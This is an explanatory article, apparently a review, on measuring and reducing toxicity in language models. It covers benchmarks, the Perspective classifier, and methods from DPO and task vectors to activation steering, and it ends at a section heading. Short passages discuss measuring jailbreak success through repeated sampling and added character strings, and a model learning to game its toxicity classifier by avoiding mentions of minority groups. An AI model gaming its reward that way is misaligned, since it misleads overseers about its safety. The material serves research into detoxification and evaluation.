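# Detoxifying language models trained on harmful text: does exposure make them easier to control?

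## The question and how it is measured

Detoxification is any method that makes a language model less likely to produce rude, hateful or threatening text. Models need it because developers train them on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text is abusive. Developers commonly filter out much of the abuse before training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questioned that practice, arguing that a model with more exposure to toxic text can be easier to detoxify afterwards, and so may end up less toxic than a model trained on clean text. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what one measures and when.

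### How a model comes to produce toxic text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and they repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. This objective rewards predicting an insult correctly as much as predicting a recipe correctly. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything developers then do to shape the base model's behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and training on people's preferences between answers. Most people only use post-trained models, but every later stage starts from the base model and whatever it learned in pretraining.

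The toxic share of the web text is small. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the toxicity of the corpus used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and of OpenWebText, an open replica of that corpus. They classed as toxic 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus, or about 340,000 of some eight million, and 2.1% of those in OpenWebText. OpenAI had already excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums, but at least 40,000 documents in its corpus had also been shared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on one that it banned.

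### RealToxicityPrompts

Earlier researchers had got language models to produce abuse by prompting them with nonsense strings or with 60 templates that mention social groups. Gehman and colleagues tested ordinary text instead, and their dataset of about 100,000 prompts became the standard test. They took sentences from OpenWebText, scored each for toxicity between 0 and 1 with an automatic classifier, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of that range. They then split each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored that half separately. Of these prompts, 21,744 scored above 0.5 and counted as "toxic", while 77,272 did not.

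Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about a fifth of the prompts were, because the offensive part of a sentence is usually in one half of it. So roughly 28,000 of the harmless prompts are the openings of sentences that a human writer finished offensively. These prompts are harmless on their own, but they are not a random sample of harmless text.

For each prompt, the team had a model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored each one for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation for a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose there are two prompts with four continuations each. The first prompt's continuations score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and the second's score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The maxima are 0.70 and 0.30, so expected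 maximum toxicity is 0.50. Only the first prompt has a continuation that reaches 0.5, so toxicity probability is also 0.50. Some later benchmarks report the "toxic fraction", the share of all continuations that are toxic, which here is one in eight, or 12.5%.

GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the harmless prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic prompts. The other models in the study, which included GPT-1 and GPT-3, had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60 on harmless prompts. These results established the problem that base models can produce toxic text without being provoked, at least when sampled enough times.

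The same model can score very differently depending on how many continuations are sampled per prompt. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, re-ran the test on the same small GPT-2 with one continuation per harmless prompt, and about 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 tries would produce at least one toxic continuation for $1 - 0.958^{25}$, or about 66%, of prompts. The original 48% is lower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in some prompts and close to zero in many others. The comparison is rough because the replication is small and the two teams used versions of the classifier from years apart.

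### The classifier behind the scores

Nearly all of these numbers come from the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to moderate online comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition concerns harm to other participants in a conversation, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out, and the scores are unlikely to mean much for generated text that differs from comments in length, topic or style. Gehman and colleagues ran a small check in which three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations by hand. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the continuations, which are the kind of text that detoxification research needs it to score. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores was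 also lower for the continuations, at 0.65 compared with 0.83 for the web documents.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that a Perspective toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence under an artificial split, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real corpus resembles. This contradicts the usual reading, spelled out in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten readers would find the text toxic. The score doesn't measure severity either. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* also reviews evidence that the classifier misjudges some dialects and text about minority groups, which does the most damage when developers use it to filter training data.

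Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. Twenty-four places in the ranking by toxic fraction changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. One detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its publication. A new method scored today therefore gets an unfair advantage over a rival whose figure is copied from an older paper. Comparisons within one study, where a team scores everything at the same time, avoid this particular problem.

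The service still runs, but not for long. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no help with migration. Evaluation suites as recent as *aiXamine* (2025) pair RealToxicityPrompts with this API, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to repeat such measurements. There is no agreed successor. Hartmann and colleagues went through the candidates:

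- Detoxify, an open classifier, learned from Jigsaw's own public datasets and inherits its notion of toxicity.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without notice, which recreates the old dependence.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, take a written policy as part of their input, so the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the policy.

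As a stopgap, they released the API's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with the API, but the scores don't cover text written by new models.

### ToxiGen and implicit hate

A toxicity classifier that relies on swear words will miss a vicious stereotype stated politely. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the *ToxiGen* dataset to address this weakness. It holds 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. About half are toxic, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no slur or swear word. For each group, the team collected 20 to 50 hateful sentences and 20 to 50 benign ones, and had GPT-3 write more like them. For some 14,000 statements, a second program steered GPT-3 towards words that would mislead a toxicity classifier. When GPT-3 wrote from hateful examples, the program favoured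 words that made the classifier more confident that the sentence was benign, and when it wrote from benign examples, words that made the classifier more confident that it was toxic. Human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic statements in a test sample to be hate speech.

Hartvigsen and colleagues made ToxiGen to train and test classifiers. Detoxification researchers also use it to test whether a language model can tell toxic statements from benign ones, and to prompt the model with the statements and score what it writes next. Li and colleagues do both, and they score the continuations with the Perspective API, one of the classifiers that ToxiGen's examples fool. A low score shows that a continuation contains little overt abuse, but it is weaker evidence that the continuation contains little of the insinuation that ToxiGen is built from.

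### Cost, and attack success rate

Any model stops being toxic if one damages it enough, so a toxicity score needs a measure of cost beside it. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives zero. A loss of 2.60 means that the true next token got a probability of about 1 in 13 (a geometric average), and a loss of 2.88 means about 1 in 18. The first is the loss that Li and colleagues report for a small model trained on clean web text. The second is the loss of the same model under their strongest setting of activation steering, a method that adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. Loss is a blunt measure.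 It does not show which abilities have suffered, and since they compute it on OpenWebText, which contains some toxic documents itself, a small part of any rise may simply be the intended effect.

Studies of harmful requests instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful answer, often after the researcher has disguised the prompt or added a string of characters to get around the model's training. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate depends on the way researchers count, as it does with "at least once in 25". A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, and published comparisons have set such rates beside rates from a single try. In an earlier study of Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model, 160 unaltered prompts had a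 success rate of 31% on one try. When Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues gave each prompt 50 tries at a setting that makes the output more random, 83% succeeded at least once.

The judge, usually another model, adds its own error. If a system truly gives in to a share $\alpha$ of attacks, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues work out, two systems both give in half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes lean different ways. This bears on detoxification directly, since models trained on different data may well write in different styles, and a judge may err differently on each.

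### Toxicity, compliance and dangerous knowledge

These classifiers measure toxicity by how something is said, but text can be harmful without sounding toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared scores from an earlier version of the Perspective API with human raters' judgements. Of the comments that the API scored high but people found acceptable, 82% were merely profane, such as a good-humoured grumble that began with "Damn". The comments that it scored low but people found toxic included a calm suggestion to kill people with exhaust fumes.

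Compliance with harmful requests is separate from toxicity. A model can politely help someone plan a fraud, or it can refuse the same request with an insult. Attack success rate measures the first failure but not the second. Most jailbreaking studies treat safety as refusal, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, and some of the prompts labelled "harmful" are only requests for tips on adult dating apps.

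Dangerous knowledge is different again. It is what a model could explain if every safeguard were gone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, tests models on biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons, and measures whether the safeguards survive deliberate tampering. Results here can be expected to differ from those for toxicity, because a model can assemble a short insult from common words, but a laboratory protocol consists of specific facts that a model has to get from somewhere else if it never saw them in training. Evidence that filtering works against dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it works against toxicity, and vice versa, though people cite each for the other.

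### Three forms of the question

"Does exposure make a model easier to control?" can mean at least three things that one can test.

1. Default output: of two models that differ only in their exposure to toxic text, which produces more of it when nobody intervenes?
2. Output after an intervention, at equal cost: once developers apply the same method to both, which model is less toxic for the same rise in cross-entropy loss?
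3. Durability: which model's improvement better survives later fine-tuning or hostile prompts?

The second form is ambiguous because "easier to detoxify" may refer to the size of the drop in toxicity or to the final level. A model that goes from a toxicity of 50 to 20 improves more than one that goes from 30 to 15, but it still ends up more toxic. The final level matters more to anyone who has to release a model.

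The case against exposure is that a base model reproduces the patterns in its training text, so training on more abuse should make it produce more abuse. Gehman and colleagues found some support for this when they let models write without a prompt. GPT-1, which was trained on books containing a lot of toxic text, reached high toxicity scores in fewer attempts than the others, while a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia scored much lower. On this view, attackers also cannot recover text that a model never learned from.

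The case for exposure starts from another finding in the same study. On real prompts, the Wikipedia setting was nearly as bad as the others, with a toxicity probability of 0.44 on harmless prompts, so clean associations did not prevent toxic output. If a model will produce some toxic text anyway, developers need a way to detect and suppress it, but a model trained on few toxic examples may have no distinct internal representation of toxicity for an intervention to act on. Li and colleagues add that post-training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text rather than remove them, so developers might as well make those mechanisms easy to find. They tested the idea by adding posts from the forum 4chan to a pretraining corpus.

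The two arguments could both be true of the same pair of models, because the first is mainly about default output and the second is about output after an intervention. They conflict over durability. If post-training only bypasses what a model learned from toxic text, later fine-tuning may undo the bypass, and the model with more exposure would then have more toxic behavior to revert to.

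## Methods for reducing toxicity in a trained model

Developers can detoxify a trained model by changing its weights or by intervening while it generates text. The simplest way to intervene is to ban swear words. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 by setting the probability of every word on a public list of slurs and profanities to zero. The share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell only from 48% to 43%, presumably because a model can insult or threaten people in ordinary words.

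Better methods work on something broader than a word list, and they usually make the text somewhat worse. Most studies measure this decline by perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. Lower is better. Some researchers compute the detoxified model's perplexity on text that people wrote, which shows how much worse the model has become at prediction. Others use a second model to compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output, as a rough measure of fluency. The two kinds of figures can't be compared with each other, and a low score on the second measure isn't always good, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

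### Further training on harmless text

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues a model's pretraining on a chosen kind of text, with the same next-token objective. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic text from a sample of about 150,000 OpenWebText documents. The model's toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on harmless prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones. When they trained another copy on toxic documents instead, its toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose to 0.77.

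In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied DAPT to a larger model, GPT-2 Large, using the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 63 million tokens. They got a smaller improvement, from 0.52 to 0.36 on harmless prompts. The output's perplexity, measured with a still larger GPT-2, rose from 25.5 to 31.2.

DAPT may leave so much toxicity behind partly because the model never trains on what it should avoid. The training raises the probability of harmless text in the contexts where harmless text occurs. Hostile contexts hardly appear in the new data, so the model's behaviour there changes less, which would fit the high toxicity that remains on toxic prompts.

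Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective but uses examples chosen as good outputs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. Toxicity probability fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, and output perplexity rose to 40.6, probably in part because comments are a poor match for prompts from web pages. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with a similar set of comments. The share of GPT-2 Large's generations that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 1.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 17.2. These percentages look much lower than Liu's because they count individual toxic generations, while Liu's figures count prompts that produced at least one toxic generation in 25.

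None of the detoxification methods Gehman and colleagues tried was reliable. For 327 of their prompts, every model in the study, detoxified or not, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training also uses bad examples. Each item in the dataset is a prompt with two continuations, one of them marked as better. For detoxification, the better one is harmless and the worse one is toxic. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It minimises

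$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the harmless continuation and $y_l$ the toxic one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the harmless continuation has become since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ measures the same for the toxic one. The loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ grows relative to $\rho(y_l)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss depends on the gap between them.

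At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the harmless continuation and halves that of the toxic one. The input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63. Each training step makes the harmless continuation more likely and the toxic one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could badly degrade the model's output.

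Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six base models using 24,576 English preference pairs. They tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt. Toxicity also fell in the other languages, though less in some, such as Hindi, Korean and Czech for one of the models.

| Base model | Toxicity probability, before → after | Output perplexity, before → after |
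|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

The team trained every weight of the two smallest models, but for the rest they trained only small added modules with less than 2% as many parameters as the model itself. They think this is probably why the larger models improved less. The two models with the largest drops in toxicity also had the largest relative rises in perplexity, at 26% and 37%. A higher learning rate also lowered toxicity further and made the text less fluent. The output also became less varied, most of all in Aya-23.

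The team also checked general ability on one model, the larger BLOOM, with three multiple-choice tests in four languages. No score fell by more than 0.07 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had little ability to lose on one of the tests, MMLU. It scored between 27% and 29% on that test before DPO, and guessing gives 25%.

DPO therefore reduces toxicity more than further training on harmless text did on GPT-2, though the models and prompts differ. Earlier work that Li, Yong and Bach build on suggests that DPO suppresses toxic output without removing the model's ability to produce it, which could make the reduction less durable.

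Reinforcement learning doesn't need pairs. The model writes a continuation, a scoring function rates it, and training makes highly rated continuations more likely. The usual objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $r$ is the rating. To detoxify a model, one can set $r$ to 1 minus a classifier's toxicity score. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and it protects fluency and variety. The best possible model under this objective gives each continuation a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.2, a continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 loses a factor of about 55 relative to one with a score of 0.1. It never reaches zero, though,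 so the objective itself doesn't ask for the toxic text to disappear.

This approach can also teach the model the classifier's mistakes. For example, toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, so a model can get a better score by not mentioning them. Evaluating the finished model with the same classifier would make this avoidance look like successful detoxification. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, but not on toxicity. DPO gave better control over sentiment, which is only indirect evidence about detoxification.

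### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues took the opposite route and trained a model to be toxic. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, and 57% of that copy's generations were toxic. They then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights. The result is a task vector, a list of how much the toxic training had changed each weight:

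$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau.$$

The second equation moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction, scaled by a factor $\lambda$ that the team chose using separate validation data. If toxic training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, then with $\lambda = 1$ that weight is 0.42 in the new model. The new model runs as fast as the original, and the toxic copy is no longer needed.

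On 1,000 generations, the share that the Detoxify classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which the same team also tested, did worse on both measures, at 1.8% and 17.2. But the two toxicity figures represent only eight and eighteen texts, so the ranking is much less certain than the overall improvement. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, which shows that the vector's direction matters. The more obvious method of training the model to predict toxic comments badly brought toxic generations to zero, but perplexity went above ten billion because the model had stopped producing language.

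Task vectors worked less well on a newer model, Llama 2 7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not reduce this model's toxicity effectively without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. According to the paper, part of a task vector is common to many kinds of fine-tuning, and subtracting that part damages abilities unrelated to toxicity. To find the common part, the researchers compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven unrelated models, including ones fine-tuned on physics books and Roman novels. After they removed the common part, subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

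### DExperts

DExperts makes the same contrast between toxic and harmless text, but it leaves the main model's weights alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic comments, which they call the anti-expert, and another on the 1.4 million non-toxic ones, which they call the expert. All three models read the same text at every step. Each produces a logit for every possible next token, which is a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. DExperts combines the logits as

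$$z + a\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}}),$$

where $z$ is the main model's logit and $a$ is the strength. A token loses probability if the anti-expert favours it more than the expert does.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, an insult and a neutral word, and that $a = 1$.

| | Insult | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Anti-expert | 3.0 | 1.0 |
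| Combined | 2.0 + (0.5 − 3.0) = −0.5 | 1.5 + (1.5 − 1.0) = 2.0 |

With two tokens, the probability of the insult depends only on the difference between their logits. The main model alone gives it a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. Combining the models lowers it to $1/(1+e^{2.5})$, or about 0.08. At $a = 2$, the strength that Liu and colleagues used, it would be about 0.004.

In practice they first discard the tokens that the main model considers very unlikely and only adjust the rest. Otherwise a large difference between the two small models could promote a word that makes no sense in the sentence. They tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, alongside several alternatives:

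| Method, on GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| The expert on its own | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

In the fourth row, the main model takes the expert's place in the formula. In the two-token example, this version lowers the insult's probability only to about 0.27, because the main model also gives the insult a high probability. In the real test, it still reduced toxicity far more than DAPT did. So most of the reduction came from the model trained on toxic comments, and adding the expert mainly restored fluency. The expert and the anti-expert both produce text in the style of online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels that shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity.

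DExperts doesn't need much toxic text. With about 650 comments for the anti-expert and a similarly small set for the expert, it reduced toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, the best rival method in the study. DExperts can also detoxify a model whose weights are secret. Liu and colleagues used it on the smallest GPT-3 model, where OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The method requires running two extra models for every token, although small ones work. With the smallest GPT-2 as both expert and anti-expert, toxicity probability on GPT-2 Large was 0.118, but output perplexity rose to 38.2.

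### Inference-time intervention

Other methods change the main model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on. PPLM, an early example, uses a toxicity classifier to calculate how to change them at each step. It had the lowest toxicity probability in Gehman and colleagues' tests, 0.17 on harmless prompts. But it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they sampled only ten continuations per prompt. Sampling fewer continuations by itself lowers the toxicity probability. When Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations per prompt, it scored 0.518, practically the same as no detoxification.

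Inference-time intervention (ITI) is much cheaper because it works out the change once, in advance, and then adds the same change at every token. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. It acts on attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect examples with and without the property. The team used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, built from 817 questions that each had several true and false answers.
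2. Run each example through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear probe on four-fifths of the examples to tell true from false using that head's output alone, and test it on the rest. In LLaMA-7B the best head reached 83.3%, and many were no better than guessing.
4. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the best $K$. The team settled on 48.
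5. For each of these heads, find a direction $\theta$. The direction from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones worked better than the probe's own direction. Then measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
6. During generation, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where $\alpha$ is the strength.

Because the additions are constant, developers can write them into the model once and run it with almost no extra computation. The team preferred a strength of 15, which moves each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, the score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText rose from 2.56 to 2.92. At higher strengths the combined score fell again, because the model more often answered that it had no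 comment.

Detoxification with ITI uses harmless and toxic text in place of true and false answers. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* applies ITI this way to compare models trained with and without 4chan posts. Because ITI relies on finding toxicity in the model's own activations, it is well suited to testing whether exposure makes toxicity easier to locate. For the same reason, its results may not carry over to DExperts, which uses separate models to contrast toxic and harmless text.

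### LM-Steer

LM-Steer acts at the last step before the model chooses a token. At that point the model has condensed the text so far into a context vector $c$, and it holds an output embedding $e_v$, another vector, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The logit of a token is the dot product $c^\top e_v$. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replace each embedding with $e_v + \epsilon W e_v$, so that the logit becomes

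$$c^\top e_v + \epsilon\, c^\top W e_v.$$

LM-Steer trains only the matrix $W$, which for GPT-2 Large has 0.2% as many parameters as the model. Training uses a positive $\epsilon$ to make non-toxic comments likely and a negative $\epsilon$ to make toxic comments likely. Afterwards, a user sets $\epsilon$ to a positive value and generates text as usual. The correction to a word's logit depends on $c$, so LM-Steer can penalise a word in one sentence but not in another. A fixed penalty for each word can't do this, and one such method had a toxicity probability of 0.154 on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.089 for LM-Steer.

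With LM-Steer, GPT-2 Large's output had a perplexity of 28.3. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity probability fell further, to 0.059, but perplexity was 43.6. Both models look less toxic than DExperts, which scored 0.128, but the comparison isn't fair. The DExperts figures in Han and colleagues' table are identical to those published two years earlier, so the toxicity scores come from an older version of the Perspective API, and a different model computed the perplexity.

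Human raters saw much smaller differences. Four students compared pairs of continuations from LM-Steer and plain GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of cases and GPT-2's less toxic in 19%, and called the rest ties. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers make the same comparison for DExperts, and the workers rated its continuations less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's. These results are consistent with the large drops in toxicity probability. A single GPT-2 continuation is seldom toxic, so raters see no difference in most pairs. Toxicity probability is based on whether at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, which makes the same change look larger. Someone who reads one output at a time would notice much less improvement than the drops in toxicity probability suggest.

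### Steering methods in 2026

Activation steering is still an active field, though the scores on GPT-2 are now mostly of historical interest. The standard method is now simpler than ITI. Researchers average a layer's activations over toxic examples and over harmless ones, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations during generation. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared this difference-of-means method with ITI and with its own new method, LocUS, on three chat models, using questions written to draw out toxic answers.

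| | Mistral-7B: toxicity (perplexity) | DeepSeek-7B: toxicity (perplexity) | Llama-8B: toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.237 (7.2) | 0.241 (10.7) | 0.132 (9.4) |
| Difference of means | 0.060 (8.2) | 0.042 (12.0) | 0.028 (11.2) |
| ITI | 0.102 (8.1) | 0.332 (11.0) | 0.145 (9.8) |
| LocUS | 0.020 (8.2) | 0.026 (13.5) | 0.020 (14.3) |

ITI more than halved the toxicity rate on Mistral-7B but raised it on the other two models. Tallini and colleagues suggest that the problem is how ITI chooses attention heads. It uses a probe to find heads whose activations show whether text is toxic. Many heads meet this test, but only a few push the model strongly towards toxic words. This weakens any argument that a good probe implies good control, since a model can represent toxicity clearly in places where steering does little to reduce it.

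LocUS chooses heads by their effect on words instead. It finds the directions in the model's activations that raise the probability of tokens typical of toxic text, then keeps the heads whose output a few of these directions explain unusually well. In Mistral-7B, this left 42 of 1,024 heads. Within each one, LocUS discards any part of the steering vector that doesn't lie along the chosen directions. The method still worked when the toxic and harmless examples came from online comments rather than from the benchmark. On a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters, it reduced the toxicity rate from 0.286 to zero, while perplexity rose from 5.8 to 9.1. On the same model, the plain difference of means reduced the toxicity rate to 0.020 but raised perplexity only to 7.3.

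LocUS depends on a vocabulary, so it only works for properties that show in word choice, as Tallini and colleagues acknowledge. It would probably miss stereotypes expressed in polite language, like those in ToxiGen. With both LocUS and the difference of means, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point, but the team had only considered strengths that kept at least 99% of the original score on validation data. They allowed perplexity to double, and performance worsened mostly on that measure.

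Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, found a larger loss of knowledge. They steered two Llama models towards various languages and seven behaviours, one of which was toxicity. Average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering and 62.3% with a constant push. They then trained a small gate at each layer that uses the current activations to set the strength of the push, making it weaker when the model needs less correction. With the gates, accuracy was 68.1%. Applying two constant pushes at once, such as one for Arabic and one for a behaviour, reduced accuracy to 41.6%, and gates trained together brought it back up to 63.9%. These are averages over many steering targets, so they are better evidence of how steering in general affects accuracy than of how detoxification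 does.

Steering every token may also be unnecessary. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random share of tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of them kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer should preserve more fluency. On both models, steering about half the tokens also reduced toxicity more than a carefully written safety instruction in the prompt did. This comparison is useful because most developers would try an instruction first, and many studies of steering don't test one.

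### Toxic text as a tool

All of these methods except word bans, DAPT and supervised fine-tuning use toxic examples, if only to train a classifier. Liu and colleagues trained their anti-expert on toxic comments, and Ilharco and colleagues derived their task vector from a copy of GPT-2 that they had deliberately made toxic. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) used posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board to decide which internal connections to cut in GPT-2 Small. The researchers looked for cuts that would make the model bad at predicting those posts but still good at predicting ordinary web text.

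A developer can therefore benefit from toxic text without adding any to the deployed model's pretraining data. The anti-expert is a separate model, and a developer can delete the toxic copy after the subtraction. DPO keeps toxic text less separate, since the deployed model itself trains on toxic continuations, although this training makes it less likely to produce them.

This narrows the case for exposure during pretraining. If the aim is only to have a good model of toxic language, a small anti-expert trained on a few hundred comments may be enough. Exposure is more useful for methods such as ITI and difference-of-means steering, which need the deployed model to represent toxicity in a form that they can find and change. But none of these experiments varied the amount of toxic text in the pretraining data. GPT-2's corpus contained plenty of it, so the anti-expert had already been exposed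 to toxic text before it was trained on the 650 comments. It might need many more comments if it started from a model trained on clean text.

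## What detoxification changes inside a model

Training can lower a model's toxicity score in two ways. It may erase the mechanisms that let the model write abuse, or it may suppress them, leaving them intact but less likely to activate. Ordinary output looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the model's weights and activations.

### Toxic directions in GPT-2

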